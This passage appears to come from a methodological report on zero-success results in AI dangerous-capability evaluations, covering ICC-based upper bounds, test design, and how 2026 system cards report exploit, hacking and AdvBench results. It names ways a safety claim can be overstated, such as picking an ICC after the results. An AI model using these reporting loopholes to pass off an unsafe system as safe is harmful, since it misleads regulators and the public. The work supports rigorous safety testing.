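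New tasks can cost far more than new attempts, though, because somebody has to write and check them. If c is the cost of a new task divided by the cost of an attempt, a budget pays for a number of tasks proportional to 1/(c+m). The variance of the measured success rate is proportional to [ρ + (1−ρ)/m] divided by the number of tasks. Minimising it gives

m = √[c(1−ρ)/ρ].

This is the formula in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, rewritten in terms of the ICC. On the LeetCode problems, repetition was worthwhile only when a new problem took more than about 3.5 times the resources of one attempt, and five attempts per problem were optimal when it took about 88 times as much. With an ICC of 0.3, ten attempts per task are optimal if a new task takes 43 times the resources of one attempt.

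The formula minimises a variance, but it is also a reasonable guide to the upper bound when every attempt fails. Suppose adding a new task uses as much of the budget as ten attempts. The 20 tasks with ten attempts each then use the equivalent of 400 attempts. The table lists designs that would have fit within that budget, with the upper bound for each if every attempt failed.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Bound with the ICC capped at 0.3 | Bound without a cap |
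|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 33 | 2 | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| 26 | 5 | 4.1% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 4.7% | 13.9% |

With the cap, five attempts per task give the lowest of these bounds, close to the formula's value of 4.8. Without it, each repeated attempt leaves less money for new tasks and raises the bound. An evaluator who doesn't yet have evidence for a cap should therefore begin with one attempt per task.

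Some methods choose more carefully which tasks to repeat, but they are designed to estimate the average over a fixed set of tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, point out that a single run per task cannot show whether other runs would agree. One of their designs runs 880 coding tasks once and reruns a random 220 of them. On recorded results from a coding benchmark, their main method gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. But at a success rate of 1%, only about two of the 220 rerun tasks would have succeeded the first time. Rerunning the solved tasks gives more information about the ICC for the same money, but Cheng and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies when reruns are chosen based on earlier results.

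Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, run a short pilot on every task, use the results to estimate how variable each task's outcomes are, and give more attempts to the most variable tasks. With 8 to 64 attempts per task, this reduced the variance of the benchmark average by 13% to 34%, averaged over their test cases. If every pilot attempt fails, all tasks look equally variable, so the method has no basis for giving one task more attempts than another.

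If trying a new task takes little more time or money than repeating an old one, the evaluator can try 200 tasks once instead of 20 tasks ten times. If all 200 attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.5%, whatever the ICC. If the success rate is really 1%, the evaluator has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success and will see two on average. Rerunning each solved task ten times will therefore add about 20 attempts.

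## Choosing a value and reporting the result

An evaluator usually needs to know only whether the ICC is low enough for the claim the evaluation is meant to support, not its exact value. Some claims hold or fail whatever the ICC is, so it makes sense to start with the claim and consider the ICC only if it could change whether the claim holds.

Suppose again that a developer has promised extra safeguards unless the success rate is below 5%, and that the system has failed all ten attempts at each of 20 tasks.

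### Stating the claim before the run

A testable claim specifies a population of tasks, a quantity, a threshold and a confidence level. Here the claim is that single attempts at tasks from this population succeed less than 5% of the time, with 95% confidence.

A report should make clear which quantity it gives, because developers also report the chance of at least one success in several attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the document it published about the model's tests, gives both figures for a set of hacking challenges. The model succeeded in 90% of single attempts and solved every challenge at least once in 30 attempts. If the developer's promise concerned users who can try ten times, the upper bound for the 20 tasks would be 13.9%, and no value of the ICC could lower it.

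The claim should also say whether the measured rate or its upper bound has to be below the threshold. The same card sets a threshold of more than 50% on 45 difficult software problems, averaged over ten trials. Sonnet 4.6 solved 21.7 problems on average, just under the 22.5 required, and Anthropic counted this as below the threshold. If only the measured rate has to be below the threshold, a record with no successes would count as below any threshold, even with a single task.

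*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for documenting evaluations in high-stakes fields, has evaluators set minimum scores before the results are in, so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit them. The researchers set none for their own trial of the framework and reported this as one of the trial's findings.

The 95% level is only a convention. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be and the odds before testing. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want the results to favour the safe hypothesis by a factor of 100. If the safe hypothesis is a success rate of 2.5% and the unsafe one is 5%, this takes 178 failed tasks with one attempt each, compared with 59 for a 95% upper bound of 5%.

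### The tipping ICC

The next step is to calculate the bound that holds for every ICC. If it is below the threshold, the evaluator can report it and stop. For 20 failed tasks the bound is 13.9%, so meeting a lower threshold depends on the ICC being low.

The tipping ICC is the value at which the upper bound equals the threshold. With the plug-in bound, it takes three steps:

effective sample size needed = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

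design effect allowed = 200 / 58.4 = 3.42

tipping ICC = (3.42 − 1) / 9 = 0.27.

The sharp bound gives a slightly higher value. At an overall success rate of 5%, the worst population produces 200 failures exactly 5% of the time when the system succeeds on 35.5% of its attempts at solvable tasks. The ICC is then (0.355 − 0.05)/0.95, or 0.32.

A beta-binomial model would raise the tipping ICC to 0.50, but the evaluator should use 0.32 unless there is evidence that p follows a beta distribution.

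### Is the true ICC below 0.32?

On benchmarks where AI systems succeed regularly, most measured ICCs lie between 0.3 and 0.9, so these measurements offer almost no support for a cap of 0.32.

Results at low success rates are more favourable. Of the 12 ICCs calculated from Li and colleagues' harder business tasks, seven were clearly below 0.32, three were about equal to it and two were above. But the spread of those values implies a probability of about 29% that the ICC for a new model in a new business area would exceed 0.32. At an ICC of 0.7, near the top of the prediction interval, a system with a 5% success rate could fail all 200 attempts 23% of the time.

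The 20 tasks therefore do not support the 5% claim unless the evaluator has a specific reason to expect a low ICC. The best reason would be an ICC measured on closely related tasks with the same set-up, with an upper limit below the tipping ICC. A typical ICC from other benchmarks is not a sufficient reason.

An upper limit on the ICC has its own error rate. If the evaluator wants an overall error rate of 5% and splits it evenly between the ICC and the success rate, the tipping ICC falls from 0.32 to 0.25. The ICC's upper limit would be below 0.25 if, for example, the evaluator tried many related tasks once, reran each of the 13 that the system solved, and saw all 13 reruns fail. Even if reruns of solved tasks passed only 10% of the time, all 13 would fail only about a quarter of the time.

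### More tasks instead of a lower ICC

Adding tasks is usually easier. The table shows how many failed tasks are needed to support the 5% claim, with ten attempts at each task.

| Cap on the ICC | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 53 |
| none | 59 |

Caps that the benchmark results could justify reduce the number of tasks only modestly. A cap of 0.7 reduces it from 59 to 42 but requires 420 attempts, whereas 59 tasks with one attempt each need no cap.

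The figure of 59 is ln(0.05)/ln(1−ε) rounded up, where ε is the threshold. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula as a stopping rule for consecutive failures. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for AI assurance, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials for thresholds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and states that the trials must be independent.

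In the example, the evaluator already has 20 tasks and needs 39 more. Adding them after seeing the first failures does not raise the error rate, because the claim still requires the first attempts at all 59 tasks to fail. The evaluator needs to decide in advance what to do if one succeeds. With one success, the binomial limit does not drop below 5% until 93 tasks. If a system had a 5% success rate, an evaluator who ran 59 tasks and added 34 more whenever exactly one had succeeded would wrongly clear it 7.5% of the time.

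The larger evaluation may also fail to support the claim even when it is true. If the true success rate is 1%, the system will fail all 59 tasks only 55% of the time. Planning for 93 tasks from the start and allowing one success would raise the chance of supporting the claim to 76%.

### How recent evaluations report zero successes

Several evaluations from 2026 contain all-zero records. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has three, from tests of whether the model can exploit software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, has one, for a Moonshot AI model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two. None of these documents gives an interval for the zero, so the last column adds the upper bound that needs no ICC.

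| Evaluation | Tasks | Attempts per task | What counted as a success | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, Firefox 147 | 50 | 5 | a full working exploit | 5.8% |
| Sonnet 5, ExploitBench | 41 | 5, in two set-ups | running arbitrary code | 7.0% |
| Sonnet 5, OSS-Fuzz | about 830, from 228 projects | not stated | hijacking the program's control flow | 1.3% |
| Kimi K3, ExploitBench | 41 | not stated | running arbitrary code | 7.0% |
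| GPT-6 Astra, Elite hacking challenges | 7 | not stated | solving the challenge | 34.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, protein binding | 492 sites on 43 proteins | not stated | finding the one binder among five candidates | 6.7% |

For OSS-Fuzz and protein binding, the bounds use the number of projects or proteins as the sample size, because tasks from the same project or protein may succeed or fail together. The bounds apply to the average over projects or proteins.

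To calculate these bounds, a reader needs the number of tasks but not the number of attempts. The reports include enough information to calculate them, but omit much of what is needed for a tighter bound.

#### Records that settle the claim without an ICC

The OSS-Fuzz result would support a 5% threshold without an ICC, since its 228 projects are far more than the 59 needed. The protein result also needs no ICC, because its bound of 6.7% is below the indicative threshold of 30% that OpenAI had used.

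The protein result is suspect, though, because a model that named one of the five candidates at random would be right 20% of the time, yet GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%. This suggests something about its answers or their scoring kept it from getting any credit. For example, it may have named no candidate or several. A confidence bound can't reveal a fault like this. OpenAI has since retired the test, mainly because some versions of the model could infer from a variable's name that there was only one correct answer.

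#### Firefox and ExploitBench

The Firefox record nearly supports a 5% claim. Treating all 250 attempts as independent would give a bound of 1.2%, and the bound without an ICC is 5.8%. Under the sharp bound, the tipping ICC is 0.85, so supporting the 5% claim would require a much weaker argument about the ICC than in the 20-task example.

That calculation treats the 50 tasks as independent, which is doubtful. Each task starts from a different category of browser crash, but the model has the crashes from all the categories and chooses which one to develop. Attempts that start from different categories could therefore end in the same exploit.

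The card reports useful comparisons with other models. Claude Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 221 of the 250 attempts, which shows that the tasks are solvable and the test environment works. Kaur calls such a comparison a positive control and wants evaluators to report its success rate alongside a clean result. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 attempts, or 8.8%. These could have come from as few as five categories or as many as 22. With a count for each category, readers could have estimated the ICC for a closely related model on the same tasks at a low success rate.

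On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced two full exploits. According to Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5, the ExploitBench counts combine two set-ups, including one in which the model is urged to keep trying. Neither card specifies whether the five trials per task were run in each set-up or split between them, so the two exploits came from either 410 or 205 attempts. The cards also don't specify whether both exploits were for the same vulnerability. If they were, the upper limit without an ICC is 11.1%. Otherwise, it is 14.6%.

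In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 achieved code execution on "0/41 samples", while the most capable models averaged 20 of 41. The assessment includes 95% error bars for the overall benchmark scores but not for the 0/41 result.

#### Small numbers of tasks

The GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model solved none of the seven Elite challenges, which are part of a larger set of real hacking targets that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds the success rate at each difficulty level, but not the number of attempts. Astra succeeded on 39% of the Hard challenges, and if the Elite ones were no harder, it would have failed all seven only about 3% of the time. The seven failures are good evidence that Elite challenges are harder for Astra, but they are also compatible with a success rate of one in three.

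Near-zero results need intervals too. OpenAI's system card reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of 22 challenges on an internal test, or 4.5%. The upper confidence limit is 19.8%, even without adjusting for intraclass correlation. The card gives 95% intervals for some of its tests of resistance to harmful requests, so it could give one for this result too.

The result on one task is almost no evidence about other tasks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The post didn't give the number of attempts, but it warned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the simulation, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability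 advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A report on failed attempts should therefore identify the exact version of the model.

AISI resamples tasks and runs 1,000 times to get intervals for its estimates of how long a task models can complete. Like other bootstraps, this method would give an interval from 0 to 0 for the success rate if every attempt had failed.

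#### Failures with a known cause

The Sonnet 5 card also contains all-zero records that don't reflect the model's ability. With its safeguards switched off, the model reproduced 52.7% of the 1,507 software flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym. With the default safeguards on, it scored 0. The zero score would give an upper bound of 0.2%, which is reasonable for the protected product under those test conditions but too low by a factor of more than 250 as a bound on the model's ability.

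### What the assumption of independence does to a bound

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found that none reported how strongly results were correlated. Only one result in the nine documents came with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

Kaur's bound of 0.57% for 520 prompts without a harmful output illustrates why this omission matters. The prompts come from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the bound treats them as independent. The table shows what the plug-in bound would be if groups of requests shared a template, using two design effects that Kaur gives as illustrations rather than measurements of AdvBench.

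| Requests per template | ICC | Effective sample size | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent requests | 0 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 153 | 1.9% |

The larger bounds also change which claims the benchmark can support. Kaur calculates that, for a harm rate of 1%, it takes 138 independent requests to double the odds that a model is safe and 458 to raise them tenfold. It takes 299 to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5%. AdvBench's 520 requests would meet all three standards if they were independent, but with either of the two design effects, they are only enough to double the odds.

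In the extreme case where all 25 requests from a template always have the same outcome, the 520 requests give as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 13%.

### A model statement

A report on the 20 tasks could read as follows. The details of the set-up are invented.

> The evaluators drew 20 tasks at random from a pool of 600 software-exploitation tasks and ran version 2.1 of the system ten times on each, with safeguards off, a temperature of 1 and a limit of 5 million tokens per attempt. An attempt succeeded if it retrieved a hidden code from the target machine. All 200 attempts failed. A stronger model solved 14 of the 20 tasks in the same set-up. Before the run, the evaluators set out to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of single attempts at such tasks succeed. With no assumption about the ICC, the upper bound is 13.9%, so the evaluation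 does not support this claim. The results would support it if the ICC were 0.32 or less, but the evaluators cannot tell whether it is that low when every attempt failed. ICCs calculated from Li and colleagues' 2026 results for three models on business tasks with low success rates range from 0.07 to 0.68. If the system also failed its first attempt at 39 new tasks from the pool, the results would support the claim whatever the ICC.

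Four errors are common in such statements, and each of them could make the 5% claim look justified.

If the software returns an ICC of 0 and the evaluator uses it, the upper bound for the 20 tasks drops from 13.9% to 1.5%. The evaluator should report that the record gives no usable estimate of the ICC.

An ICC chosen after the result is hard to trust because small changes in its value can reverse the conclusion. With the sharp bound, a cap of 0.30 gives 4.7%, which supports the claim, but a cap of 0.35 gives 5.4%, which does not. An evaluator can find a published value to justify either cap. The statement should give the date the evaluator chose the cap, or report the tipping ICC and let readers judge.

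Readers can't make that judgment if a report borrows a value without giving its source. For example, "ICC from GAIA Level 3" could mean 0.304 for GPT-4o, which would give a bound of 4.8% for the 20 tasks, or 0.629 for GPT-5, which would give 9.2%. Readers need to know the model, tasks, success rate, settings and estimator behind the number.

Counting attempts as tasks overstates the size of an evaluation. With 15 attempts at each of the 20 tasks, an evaluator would have 300 failures, which would seem to meet the 299 required for a 1% threshold. But without an ICC, the upper bound would still be 13.9%.
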